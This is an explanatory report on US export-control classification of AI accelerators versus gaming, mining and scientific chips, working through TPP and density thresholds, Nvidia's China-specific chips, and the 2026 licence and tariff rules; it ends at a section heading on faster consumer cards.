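# Telling AI Accelerators Apart from Gaming, Mining and Scientific Chips

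## The chips to be told apart and who has to do it

An AI accelerator is a chip that its maker builds or sells mainly to train or run artificial intelligence (AI) models in data centres. Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPU are examples. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the export of such chips to China and some other countries. Researchers have also proposed international agreements under which governments would declare their AI chips and let inspectors count them. Any rule of this kind needs a way to recognise the chips it covers.

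Three other kinds of chip can be confused with AI accelerators. Gaming graphics processors (gaming GPUs) do much of the same arithmetic. Scientific accelerators, which laboratories buy for simulation and other numerical work, have often been the same products as AI accelerators. Mining ASICs compute one cryptocurrency's hash function and little else, so their arithmetic is quite different, but they are made in the same factories and run in similar buildings.

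### What AI training needs from a chip

Current AI models are neural networks, programs that consist largely of a very long list of numbers called weights. To process text, the computer turns it into numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums to the next layer of the network. Multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total is called a multiply-accumulate operation. In training, the computer also compares the network's output with the desired output, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly. It repeats this over a huge body of data.

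Nearly all of the work is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, and chip designers have built circuits for that purpose. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) dates the main step at Nvidia to 2017, when the company added units it calls Tensor Cores. Each unit multiplied two four-by-four matrices and added a third in one tick of the chip's clock. The result has sixteen entries and each takes four multiply-accumulates, so one unit performed 64 per tick, compared with one for an ordinary core.

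President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second, roughly the H100's peak at 16-bit precision, would take about 3,200 years to do that many. Ten thousand such chips would take just under four months, and longer in practice, because real chips run below their peak. Large-scale AI work therefore often takes thousands of specialised chips in one data centre, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes.

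Fast arithmetic helps little if memory can't supply data quickly enough. Most AI accelerators therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor, while gaming cards use a cheaper type, GDDR. Even with HBM, memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared Nvidia's fastest GPU of each year from 2007 to 2025 and found that 16-bit speed grew by 68.7% a year and memory bandwidth by 29.6%.

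The chips also need fast links to one another. Each chip handles a share of the data or the model, and the chips must exchange results at every step before any can continue. Running a finished model, called inference, uses the same arithmetic but puts less load on the links beyond a single server or rack.

### Numerical precision

Computers store a number in a fixed count of binary digits, or bits. More bits make the number more precise but take up more memory, chip area and time.

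A simulation might start at 100 degrees and add 0.01 degree at each step. In 64-bit arithmetic the first sum is right to about thirteen decimal places, and in 32-bit arithmetic to about five. In 16-bit arithmetic the numbers near 100 are 0.0625 apart, so the computer rounds 100.01 back to 100 and the temperature never rises. A common 8-bit format can't represent 100, and its nearest values are 96 and 104.

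Such an error would ruin a climate model, but a neural network tolerates it because each output depends on the sum of many rough products whose errors tend to cancel. Training programs usually also keep a 32-bit copy of the weights, so that small adjustments do not vanish as the 0.01 did. On Nvidia's chips, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed. The exception is 64-bit arithmetic, which is slower than 32-bit by a factor of roughly 16 or more because AI work seldom uses it. A speed figure therefore means little without its precision, so the US measure of a chip's speed, total processing performance, includes the bit length.

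### The four classes

The prices below are rough figures for new hardware, and shortages often push street prices higher.

| | AI accelerator | Gaming GPU | Mining ASIC | Scientific accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Matrix multiply-accumulate | The same, plus graphics circuits | One fixed hash function | Multiply-accumulate |
| Main precision | 16 and 8 bits, increasingly 4 | 32 bits for graphics, 16 and 8 for AI features | Whole numbers only | 64 bits |
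| Memory | HBM | GDDR | Hardly any in Bitcoin machines | Usually HBM |
| Links between chips | Fast and dedicated | Usually just the PC's expansion slot | An ordinary network connection | Fast |
| Buyer | Cloud companies, AI laboratories | PC owners | Mining companies | National laboratories, universities |
| Price | Tens of thousands of dollars | A few hundred to about 2,000 dollars | A few thousand dollars for a machine with hundreds of chips | About ten thousand dollars and up |

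AI accelerators and gaming GPUs have similar circuits. Nvidia's Ampere generation of 2020 came in more than a hundred varieties, from laptop parts to data-centre boards. One Ampere chip, the GA102, is used in both GeForce gaming cards and the A40, a data-centre product. The GA100, Nvidia's dedicated data-centre chip of that generation, differs from the GA102 in measurable ways. For example, it uses HBM, and each of its processing blocks has 32 cores for 64-bit arithmetic, while the GA102's have two.

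AI and scientific accelerators also share circuits, though less than they used to. The 64-bit speed of Nvidia's top chips peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since, as the company has given chip space to low-precision units instead.

A mining ASIC has none of the multiply-accumulate circuits that an AI programmer needs. But mining ASICs and AI accelerators come from the same foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs), and both need buildings with a heavy power supply and strong cooling. The term "ASIC" adds to the confusion because it stands for application-specific integrated circuit, which also describes Google's TPU. Miners of some currencies have also used ordinary gaming GPUs, so a "mining chip" may physically be a gaming GPU.

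### How a US export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter first has to find out whether the regulations apply. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they cover everything inside the United States, US-origin goods anywhere in the world, and foreign-made goods in which controlled US content exceeds a set share of the value, normally 25%, or 10% for a few heavily sanctioned destinations.

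They also cover some goods with no American parts. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a chip from a foreign factory can fall under US law if the factory, or an essential machine in it, is itself the product of certain US technology or software. Chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea depend on such machines, so the rules let a US agency control chips that never enter the United States. The 2024 version of the rule for advanced computing chips applied to listed destinations and to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS has since extended it to all destinations, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule still applied worldwide after it was rewritten in November 2026.

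The next step is to classify the chip using the control list kept by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Each entry on the list has a five-character code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3A090, the entry for advanced computing chips, the 3 stands for electronics, the A for a group of physical products and the last three digits for the particular entry. Computers and boards that contain such chips fall under 4A090. The BIS guide *Classify your item* says exporters can find the code by asking the manufacturer, working it out themselves or requesting a ruling from BIS. Goods that match no entry are labeled EAR99 and can go to most customers freely.

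Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item's ECCN, where it is going, who will use it and for what, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commodity Jurisdiction* page. Most US commercial exports need no licence. Some that would otherwise need one qualify for a licence exception, which lets an exporter ship without applying if it meets the conditions in the regulations.

For the rest, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) judges each application under a published policy, which can change even if the chip does not. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the change carried out President Trump's decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X in return for a 25% fee.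 Both chips still needed a licence.

Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) texts of late 2026 use "Super Intelligence (SI)" where earlier ones have "artificial intelligence", which can mislead anyone searching them. The change follows Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026. One example is BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the interim final rule in force since 19 November. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, the order gives SI the meaning that US law already gives to AI, and it exempts older rules. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is therefore an AI chip, and the new term does not change which chips the rules cover.

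### Who decides, and what they can see

The compliance officer at the company that designs a chip knows the most about it, including its speed at every precision, its layout, its price and its sales pitch. This officer normally makes the first classification, and resellers tend to copy it. But the officer may not know where the chip goes once a distributor resells it.

A foundry receives a chip design as a set of layout files. Its engineers know the manufacturing process and the chip's size and can estimate the transistor count, but the files do not show who will buy the chip or what software it will run. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) nevertheless made foundries a checkpoint, and BIS tightened their duties in November 2026.

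Customs officers have a crate, an invoice and a declaration to go on. The tariff code on the declaration doesn't show whether a card is controlled, because tariff codes are not linked to ECCNs, and controlled and uncontrolled cards may share the same code. An inspector at the destination can count machines and read model numbers, but only with access to the building. BIS has had difficulty inspecting licensed users in China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

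Cloud operators know who pays, how many chips each customer uses and how much electricity and network traffic the work consumes. They often do not know what a customer is computing or who ultimately owns the customer. Ownership has mattered legally since November 2026, because operators may need a licence to supply large amounts of computing power to companies with a parent in China. BIS expects them to investigate both direct and indirect ownership.

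Treaty drafters have no particular chip to examine and must write a definition that will fit chips nobody has designed yet. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect that an agreement would name certain chips as "AI chips" and exclude others, as US controls do. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and several distant sites can increasingly train one model together. They think physical inspections could start immediately if states allowed them. The weak point is the definition of an AI chip. Sastry and colleagues use "AI chips" to mean "data center-grade, high-end chips targeted at AI use cases", which is clear enough for a policy paper, but an inspector cannot measure what a chip is "targeted at".

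### False alarms and misses

A classification can flag a harmless chip, such as a gaming card bought for games (a false alarm), or let through a chip that the rule is meant to cover (a miss).

A false alarm first hurts the maker, which loses a sale or waits for a licence, and the gamer or university that wanted the chip, and they notice and complain. A miss usually earns the maker money and harms the public that the rule is meant to protect, perhaps years later and in a way nobody can trace to one shipment. The maker, which knows the chip best, therefore has a commercial reason to fear false alarms more than misses. Legal penalties only partly correct this. The Congressional Research Service points out that BIS's "knowledge" standard limits how far a company answers for the final use of its exports. Punishment can also be slow. Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty in 2025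 over sales to a Chinese military university that had begun in 2015.

A miss can also occur when everyone applies the rule correctly, if BIS has set the threshold in the wrong place. After BIS controlled Nvidia's A100 in October 2022, Nvidia released a version for China, the A800, with chip-to-chip links cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, which put it below the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a related chip, the H800, for its language model. BIS brought both chips under control in 2023.

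Gaming cards far outnumber AI accelerators, so even a test with a low error rate can flag more gaming cards than accelerators. Suppose a country imports a million gaming cards and 10,000 accelerators in a year, and a test misclassifies 2% of each. It flags 9,800 accelerators and misses 200, but it also flags 20,000 gaming cards, which make up about two thirds of all the chips flagged. In practice, officials classify models rather than individual cards, so one wrong decision about a popular model applies to every unit sold.

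Sastry and colleagues advise governments to exclude small-scale and non-AI computing from their controls, which reduces false alarms but causes some misses. They add that consumer chips are growing more powerful and could come to serve the purposes that the controls aim to prevent. The exclusion therefore causes more misses with each generation of gaming hardware.

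## Measuring a chip's performance

US export controls sort chips by two figures. Total processing performance (TPP) measures speed, and performance density measures speed per square millimetre of silicon. An exporter can work out TPP from a data sheet in a few minutes. To work out density, the exporter also needs the area of the silicon, which data sheets often omit, although makers usually publish it elsewhere.

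### TPP and performance density

In the notes to ECCN 3A090, the Bureau of Industry and Security gives this formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. The formula doubles it because chipmakers count a multiply-accumulate as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Data sheets usually give speed in TFLOPS or TOPS (trillions of operations per second), which already include the doubling, so in practice TPP is the data-sheet speed times the number of bits. An exporter who doubles the data-sheet figure again gets a TPP twice as high as it should be.

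The bit length is that of the longer input to the multiplication. If a chip multiplies a 4-bit weight by a 16-bit value, the bit length is 16. Many chips work at several precisions, and the highest resulting TPP counts. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800.

The speed used for classification is the highest the manufacturer claims "in annual or brochure", evidently a misprint for "a manual or brochure". Nobody has to test the chip, and the manufacturer can't use a lower speed than it advertises.

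Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. A die is a single piece of silicon, and a packaged chip may contain several. The applicable area includes only logic dies, not the stacks of memory beside the processor, and only those with non-planar transistors, the raised kind that foundries use for processes of about 16 nanometres and below. These limits stop a maker from lowering a chip's density by adding cheap, older silicon to the package. They also leave a small gap, because a chip made entirely with older, flat transistors has no applicable area, so its density is undefined.

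### Classifying a chip from its data sheet

The thresholds below come from BIS's February 2025 text. The November 2026 rule changed the licence requirements for these chips, but Morrison Foerster lists no change to the thresholds.

| TPP | Density below 1.6 | 1.6 to below 3.2 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
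| 1,600 to below 2,400 | Not covered | Not covered | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | Not covered | 3A090.b | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 4,800 or more | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a |

The two middle rows apply only to chips that their makers designed or marketed for data centres. The quickest order of questions is therefore:

1. Is it a digital processor? The product's name makes no difference. BIS's note to the entry lists GPUs, TPUs, neural and vision processors, reprogrammable chips and ASICs, among others.
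2. What is its highest TPP at any precision? If the answer is below 1,600, it falls outside 3A090.a and 3A090.b. If the answer is 4,800 or more, it falls under 3A090.a, whoever buys it.
3. If the TPP is in between, did the maker design or market the chip for data centres? If not, the entry does not apply.
4. If so, what is its density? The table then gives the class.

Considering a chip's market before its performance density saves work, because a maker of laptop chips may never need to find the die area. But many cases then depend on a judgement about marketing, which is harder to check than a number.

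The class affects how an exporter can ship a chip. A licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing may cover data-centre chips under 3A090.b and non-data-centre chips under 3A090.a, but it does not cover data-centre chips under 3A090.a. For shipments to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, the exporter first notifies BIS. The government then has 25 days to decide whether the exception applies or the exporter needs a licence, according to the National Law Review's *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying and Reinforcing the Restrictions* (2023).

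Since November 2026 the licence requirement has again covered three country groups, including the arms-embargoed countries, and BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. A buyer's parent company can also trigger the requirement. In May 2026 guidance, BIS (2026) said that the rule covering companies with a parent in China, even if the companies are located elsewhere, dates from November 2023.

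Most chips are shipped inside computers or circuit boards, which 4A090 covers. A commenter on the 2022 rule asked BIS to exempt civilian computers containing only one such chip. BIS (2023) refused because exporters could then evade the control by building chips into larger products. 4A090 does not apply to special-purpose machines such as DNA sequencers and network routers, because BIS does not classify them as computers, but they may fall under another entry.

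### The H100 worked through

Nvidia's data sheet for the H100, in the version for large servers, advertises 1,979 TFLOPS at 16 bits "with sparsity". The dense figure, which assumes no shortcuts, is half that, 989.4 TFLOPS. The calculation is:

- MacTOPS: 989.4 ÷ 2 = 494.7
- TPP: 2 × 494.7 × 16 = about 15,830
- Density: 15,830 ÷ 814 square millimetres = about 19.4

The H100's TPP and performance density are therefore more than three times the thresholds of 4,800 and 5.92. The exporter repeats the calculation at the other precisions to check that 15,830 is the chip's highest TPP.

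| Precision | Dense speed (TFLOPS or TOPS) | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 66.9 | About 4,280 |
| 32-bit, standard format | 66.9 | About 2,140 |
| 16-bit | 989.4 | About 15,830 |
| 8-bit | 1,978.9 | About 15,830 |

The H100's 64-bit speed alone would not reach the 4,800 threshold. Its low-precision matrix units put it far above that, and a rule about AI should give such units a high score.

BIS requires dense speeds because sparse speeds include multiplications that the chip skips. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, Nvidia's version of sparsity works on groups of four numbers, at least two of which must be zero. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to the total, so the hardware skips those two multiplications and finishes the group in half the time. The sparse speed on the data sheet still includes all four, and using it would give the H100 a TPP of about 31,660.

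A developer gets that sparse speed only by first removing half of a model's weights in the required pattern, which can reduce the model's accuracy. Sparse ratings are also hard to compare across makers, since a chip that could skip nine zeros in every ten numbers might advertise ten times its dense speed. The difference between sparse and dense ratings matters most near the thresholds. An exporter who uses the sparse rating of 150 TFLOPS at 16 bits from a data-centre card's brochure will calculate a TPP of 2,400. The correct figure, based on dense speed, is 1,200, which is below every threshold, so the mistake could delay a harmless product.

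### How Nvidia designed around the 2022 rule

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created the entry for advanced chips. The entry originally covered only chips that met two conditions. They had to reach the same speed threshold of 4,800, which BIS then called "bits x TOPS", and move data in and out at 600 gigabytes per second or more, not counting transfers to and from their own memory. Since training depends on fast links, these conditions together described chips for large AI clusters quite well.

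Nvidia's A100 narrowly met both thresholds, with a TPP of 4,992 and 600 gigabytes per second on its links. The rule covered only chips that met both, so Nvidia could avoid it by missing either one. It chose to slow the links in the A800 and H800, which affected its customers less, and kept the full low-precision speed of the A100 and H100. Del Sozzo and colleagues call the modified chips "basically identical" to the originals. Nvidia also cut the H800's 64-bit speed, which hardly matters in AI work.

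Slower links make chips spend longer waiting for each other, but programmers can reduce the waiting by dividing the work differently. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, DeepSeek reportedly did this with a few thousand H800s by improving how its software split the model and the data among them.

BIS dropped the link-speed condition in October 2023. Computing speed alone could then bring a chip under control, which is how the A800 and H800 came to be covered. The rule's preamble can confuse readers because BIS told one commenter that it was keeping the transfer-rate parameter, but the control text of 3A090 contains no such parameter.

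BIS also changed how exporters calculate speed. It had received 43 sets of comments on the 2022 rule, and several commenters complained that they could not do the calculation. The rule relied on the word "operations" without defining it, and the industry had no consistent definition either. BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous. It considered a practical guide for exporters but instead rewrote the entry and introduced TPP.

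BIS also added density to prevent workarounds such as "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips", as quoted in the National Law Review. If a designer split the H100 into six equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 2,640, well below 4,800, and a customer could buy six and link them together. But each would also have a sixth of the area, so its density would still be 19.4, and 3A090.a would still cover it.

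The density thresholds do not apply to chips with a TPP below 1,600. If an H100 were split into ten equal pieces, each would score about 1,583 and fall outside the controls. But each piece would need its own memory, circuit board and links, so the customer would pay more for the same speed and lose some of it in communication. Putting the ten pieces in one package would not avoid the controls, because BIS adds up the performance of all the processing units on an integrated circuit.

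Nvidia then designed chips for the new rule. The table shows seven of its data-centre chips, with figures from its published specifications. Link and memory speeds are in gigabytes per second.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Links between chips | Memory bandwidth | October 2022 rule | Rule since November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 | Covered | 3A090.a |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 | Not covered | 3A090.a |
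| H100 | 15,830 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | Covered | 3A090.a |
| H800 | 15,830 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | Not covered | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | Not covered | Not covered |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.1 | None | 860 | Not covered | Not covered |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | None | 300 | Not covered | Not covered |

Each of the last three chips is just below a threshold. The H20's TPP is 32 points short of 2,400, and its density is below the 3.2 that would have put it in 3A090.b anyway. The L20's TPP is over 1,600, but its density is 3.1. The L2 is dense enough to be covered at a TPP of 1,600, but its TPP is 1,544.

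### What TPP leaves out

The H20 uses the same silicon design as the H100 with most of its arithmetic capacity disabled, so it has about 15% of the H100's TPP. Its memory is faster, however, and its links to other chips are just as fast.

The H20 is suited to running finished models. A chatbot produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the model's weights from memory. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 70 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight. The H20 can read that amount about 57 times a second and the H100 about 48 times, so for a single user the H20 can be the faster chip. Each token also takes about 140 billion arithmetic operations, which the H20 could do more than 2,000 times a second. Most of its small arithmetic capacity would therefore go unused, as would almost all of the H100's.

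Operators normally process many users' requests together, so each read of the weights serves all of them and the H100's extra arithmetic capacity becomes useful. The H100 is also far better for training. Ranking the two chips by TPP therefore gives the right order for training but can give the wrong order for running trained models, which is now a large part of what AI companies need chips for.

A separate control on memory did not fill the gap. In 2024 BIS added 3A090.c, which covers HBM with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of package area. The entry excludes memory packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing. A Chinese company therefore could not freely buy stacks of fast HBM, but it could buy the same kind of memory inside an H20.

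In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China, along with any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of them. Nvidia disclosed this in a securities filing and expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments. The government imposed the requirement by notifying the company, as the regulations permit, and did not change the published thresholds. An exporter who checked only those thresholds would still have concluded that the H20 needed no licence. The government began granting licences for the H20 that August.

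The choice of measure also changes how far behind a country under export controls appears to be. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the TPP of Nvidia's B300, the highest available in the United States, with the highest TPP that Nvidia could export. The ratio was 23.6 when the H20 was the best exportable chip and 3.54 once the government agreed to sales of the H200. The B300's memory bandwidth, about 8,000 gigabytes per second, is only twice the H20's. Neither TPP nor memory bandwidth describes the whole difference, and a policy-maker who cites a ratio for one of them should say which kind of work it applies to.

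TPP also doesn't account for software. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD's fastest data-centre chip of 2025 was 12% faster than Nvidia's at 16 bits. But they see little threat to Nvidia's position, partly because its programming system, CUDA, is more efficient and more widely used than AMD's equivalent. Programmers may therefore get quite different performance from two chips with the same TPP. This difference would be hard to write into a regulation, and a software update can change it after the chips have shipped.

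### The January 2026 thresholds

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened the way for some chip sales to China in January 2026, it added memory bandwidth to its measure. BIS reviews a licence application for China case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its "total DRAM bandwidth" is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Other applications for China still face a presumption of denial. DRAM is the ordinary type of working memory, and the total includes HBM and the GDDR memory on gaming cards.

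The 2022 rule restricted chips that met both conditions, so a designer could avoid the restriction by missing one. The 2026 rule relaxes the treatment of chips that meet both conditions, so a designer has to stay under both limits to benefit. Criteria are therefore harder to avoid when they are joined with "or" in a rule that restricts and with "and" in a rule that permits.

A maker might also try to present part of a chip's memory bandwidth as interconnect bandwidth (traffic between chips), which BIS did not limit. To address this, the rule requires applicants to count all bandwidth between the chip and DRAM as memory bandwidth unless they have already counted it as interconnect bandwidth. Applicants must report both figures, the amount of memory in the package and the peak power consumption, and must explain any change in the specifications since launch.

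BIS no longer relies on the data sheet alone for these chips. A laboratory headquartered in the United States, with no stake in the sale, must check every shipment before export, though it may test a sample from each batch. It confirms TPP, both bandwidths and the memory capacity. The exporter must also show that the total TPP of a product it ships to China and Macau will not exceed half the total TPP of that product it has shipped to US customers.

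The H200 and AMD's MI325X, which BIS names as examples, fall within the limits. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, about 15,830, and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. BIS set the TPP limit less than 1% above the MI325X's TPP.

### The 2026 tariff

A tariff from the same week matches the two chips even more closely. President Trump's proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), put a 25% duty on processors that fall in either of two bands, and on goods containing them.

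| | TPP | Total DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Chip that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower band | Above 14,000 and below 17,500 | Above 4,500 and below 5,000 | H200 (15,830 and 4,800) |
| Upper band | Above 20,800 and below 21,100 | Above 5,800 and below 6,200 | MI325X (about 20,900 and 6,000) |

The bands have upper limits as well as lower ones, so the tariff does not cover faster chips. It also does not cover the H100, which has the same TPP as the H200 but memory too slow for the band. AMD's MI300X, an earlier chip with the same arithmetic speed as the MI325X, also falls outside the band because of its memory. The proclamation names no product, but Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act* identifies the H200 and the MI325X as covered by the tariff. The law firm White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232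 tariff* traces the parameters to export-control rules. The proclamation repeats the misprint "annual or brochure" from BIS's definition of TPP.

The duty applies to few uses inside the United States. The proclamation exempts chips for US data centres with more than 100 megawatts of new AI load, for research, start-ups, repairs, the public sector, and consumer and industrial products outside data centres. Chips bound for China do incur the duty, because BIS's case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States, after testing there, so chips made in Taiwan must enter the country first. The proclamation also rules out drawback, the refund importers can normally claim on goods they re-export. The tariff therefore appears to be how the government collects the 25% that President Trump wanted from these sales.

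A slower H200 variant, with memory bandwidth just under 4,500 gigabytes per second, would fall outside the tariff band. Its maker would gain little, because the export rule covers only chips that were on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Bands fitted to existing products work for this narrow purpose, but they don't show how to treat a new chip.

### Thresholds that ordinary products overtook

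Governments had this problem before AI. During the 1990s, the United States controlled computers by their composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The formula counted 64-bit arithmetic in full and gave less weight to arithmetic on shorter numbers, and it used fixed rules to combine the performance of a machine's processors.

In August 1999 Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer for the general public. It exceeded 2,000 MTOPS, the level above which exports to about fifty countries, including China, India and Russia, needed a licence or advance notice to the US government. President Clinton had announced a higher limit that July, but a waiting period for review by Congress kept the old limit in force until early 2000. Two years later the limit for those countries was 190,000 MTOPS, 95 times the old limit.

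Japan had a similar experience with a games console. Sony released the PlayStation 2 there in March 2000 for 39,800 yen. In April the Japanese trade ministry placed it under export controls because its fast image processing could, in principle, help to guide a missile. Sony obtained the required approval to sell it abroad, and the console reached American and European shops that autumn. Sony eventually sold more than 150 million units. The control added an approval step, but it seems unlikely to have kept the technology from anyone who wanted it.

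BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, a measure based on 64-bit speed. The change followed a December 2005 agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. Even with the better formula, any fixed threshold identifies unusually fast products for only a few years.

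The same thing will happen to TPP if BIS leaves the thresholds unchanged. A laptop with an AI processor that does 50 trillion operations per second at 8 bits has a TPP of 400. If such processors doubled in speed every two years, they would pass 1,600 in four years and 4,800 in a little over seven. The data-centre test would exclude laptops between the two figures, but the entry covers any chip above 4,800, whatever its market. Gaming cards are closer to 4,800, and Nvidia's RTX 4090 passed it within days of the original rule. BIS has promised regular reviews and accepts that its parameters may need to change.

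### A simple number or a complicated one

Chip designers can build to a published threshold, as Nvidia's engineers lawfully did under the 2022 and 2023 rules. An unclear rule would be harder to design around, but it would also be harder to follow. One commenter on the 2022 rule told BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it. The commenter expected smaller companies to break it unknowingly (a miss) or refuse legitimate sales out of caution (a false alarm). BIS disagreed that so few people could understand the rule, but it simplified the entry anyway.

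TPP is a reasonable compromise in most cases. Two people with the same data sheet should reach the same answer, and most chips are so far below a TPP of 1,600 that nobody needs to calculate it. Problems arise only with the few companies that have both the skill and the commercial reason to design chips near a threshold, and those companies can handle a more complicated test than a laptop maker can.

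BIS has in effect used different tests depending on how close a chip is to the threshold. A chip in 3A090.b is not fast enough for the strictest treatment, but its exporter may have to notify the government, so officials can see designs near the threshold early. This category covers a good part of the range below 4,800, and it would have included the H20 if Nvidia had made that chip slightly faster. For the sales to China that BIS reviews case by case, it adds memory limits and laboratory tests. Few companies have to meet these requirements, and the value of each shipment easily covers the cost.

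Another way to catch chips like the H20 would be to restrict a data-centre chip if either its TPP or its memory bandwidth passed a limit. The bandwidth limit could currently be set in the wide gap between gaming cards and AI accelerators. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card of 2025 moves about 1,800 gigabytes per second, less than half the H20's 4,000. But memory on gaming cards is improving too, so officials would have a second limit to keep up to date. Each alternative criterion added to a rule like this closes a loophole but also restricts some harmless products.

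A notice to a single company, like the one about the H20, restricts exactly the right chip without a new formula, but it comes late. Nvidia had been selling the H20 for more than a year when it received the notice, and had built up billions of dollars in inventory because the chip complied with the published thresholds. Frequent notices would lead companies to stay further from the thresholds, but would also make the published rule a poor guide to what they may sell.

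Whichever measure a rule uses, its drafters can keep the threshold more current by including scheduled updates. BIS has done this for the transistor counts that foundries may use to show that a chip is harmless, which rise in 2027 and 2029. To write a similar schedule for TPP, drafters would have to guess how fast chips will improve, but a wrong guess is easier to correct than a number with no date attached. Scheduled updates matter more in an international agreement, because its members would have to agree on any new figure, while a national agency can amend its own list within months.

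## Gaming and workstation graphics cards

Gaming cards are the hardest chips to separate from AI accelerators. They contain the same kind of matrix units, and the fastest have a higher TPP than some data-centre chips that need a licence. For chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800, BIS considers the maker's intended market as well as speed, so it can treat two cards with identical silicon differently.

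### The data-centre test

In the version that the Federal Register (2025) printed in January 2025, a note to ECCN 3A090 excludes from the two processor classes any chip "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" whose TPP is also below 4,800. The first condition is met only if the maker neither designed nor marketed the chip for data centres. A server chip packaged as a gaming product therefore fails because of its design, and a gaming chip fails once its maker offers it to cloud companies.

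The buyer's plans don't affect a card's classification. Cards that Nvidia designs and sells for games keep the same classification when someone puts eight of them in a server, although separate US rules on military and other sensitive uses may apply to the sale.

BIS added the note in October 2023, when it widened the controls on data-centre chips. It said the note was meant to keep the wider controls from catching more and more ordinary chips as those chips improved. It also asked the public how to define these chips more precisely, which suggests that it was not satisfied with its own wording.

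The entry does not define "datacenter", or what counts as designing or marketing a chip for one. Instead, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) tells exporters who notify BIS of a shipment to attach a data sheet or other document showing how the maker designed and marketed the chip, in particular whether for data centres or consumers. In April 2024 BIS wrote this request into the regulation, asking for the chip's "intended design goal".

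The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), whose members earn nearly all of the US chip industry's revenue, asked BIS to define "data centre". It proposed a facility that gives shared access to applications and data through a complex infrastructure of networks, computers and storage. This definition would cover a mid-sized insurer's server room as well as a cloud company's warehouse of servers. The association suggested that BIS consider adding technical limits, as BIS had done in its definition of a supercomputer.

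Without a definition, an officer has to weigh the product's features. BIS has no official checklist, but these are the obvious things to look at.

| Evidence | Suggests a gaming card | Suggests a data-centre card |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Its own fans | No fans, relies on the server's airflow |
| Display connectors | Several | Often none |
| Connection to other cards | The PC's expansion slot | Dedicated fast links |
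| Sales channel | Shops and PC makers | Server makers and cloud companies |
| Brochure | Frame rates, video editing | Training, inference, rack layouts |
| Driver licence | Forbids data-centre use | Allows it |

No single feature is decisive. Nvidia's A40, a data-centre board built on gaming silicon, has display connectors and no fans.

### The exception for faster consumer cards

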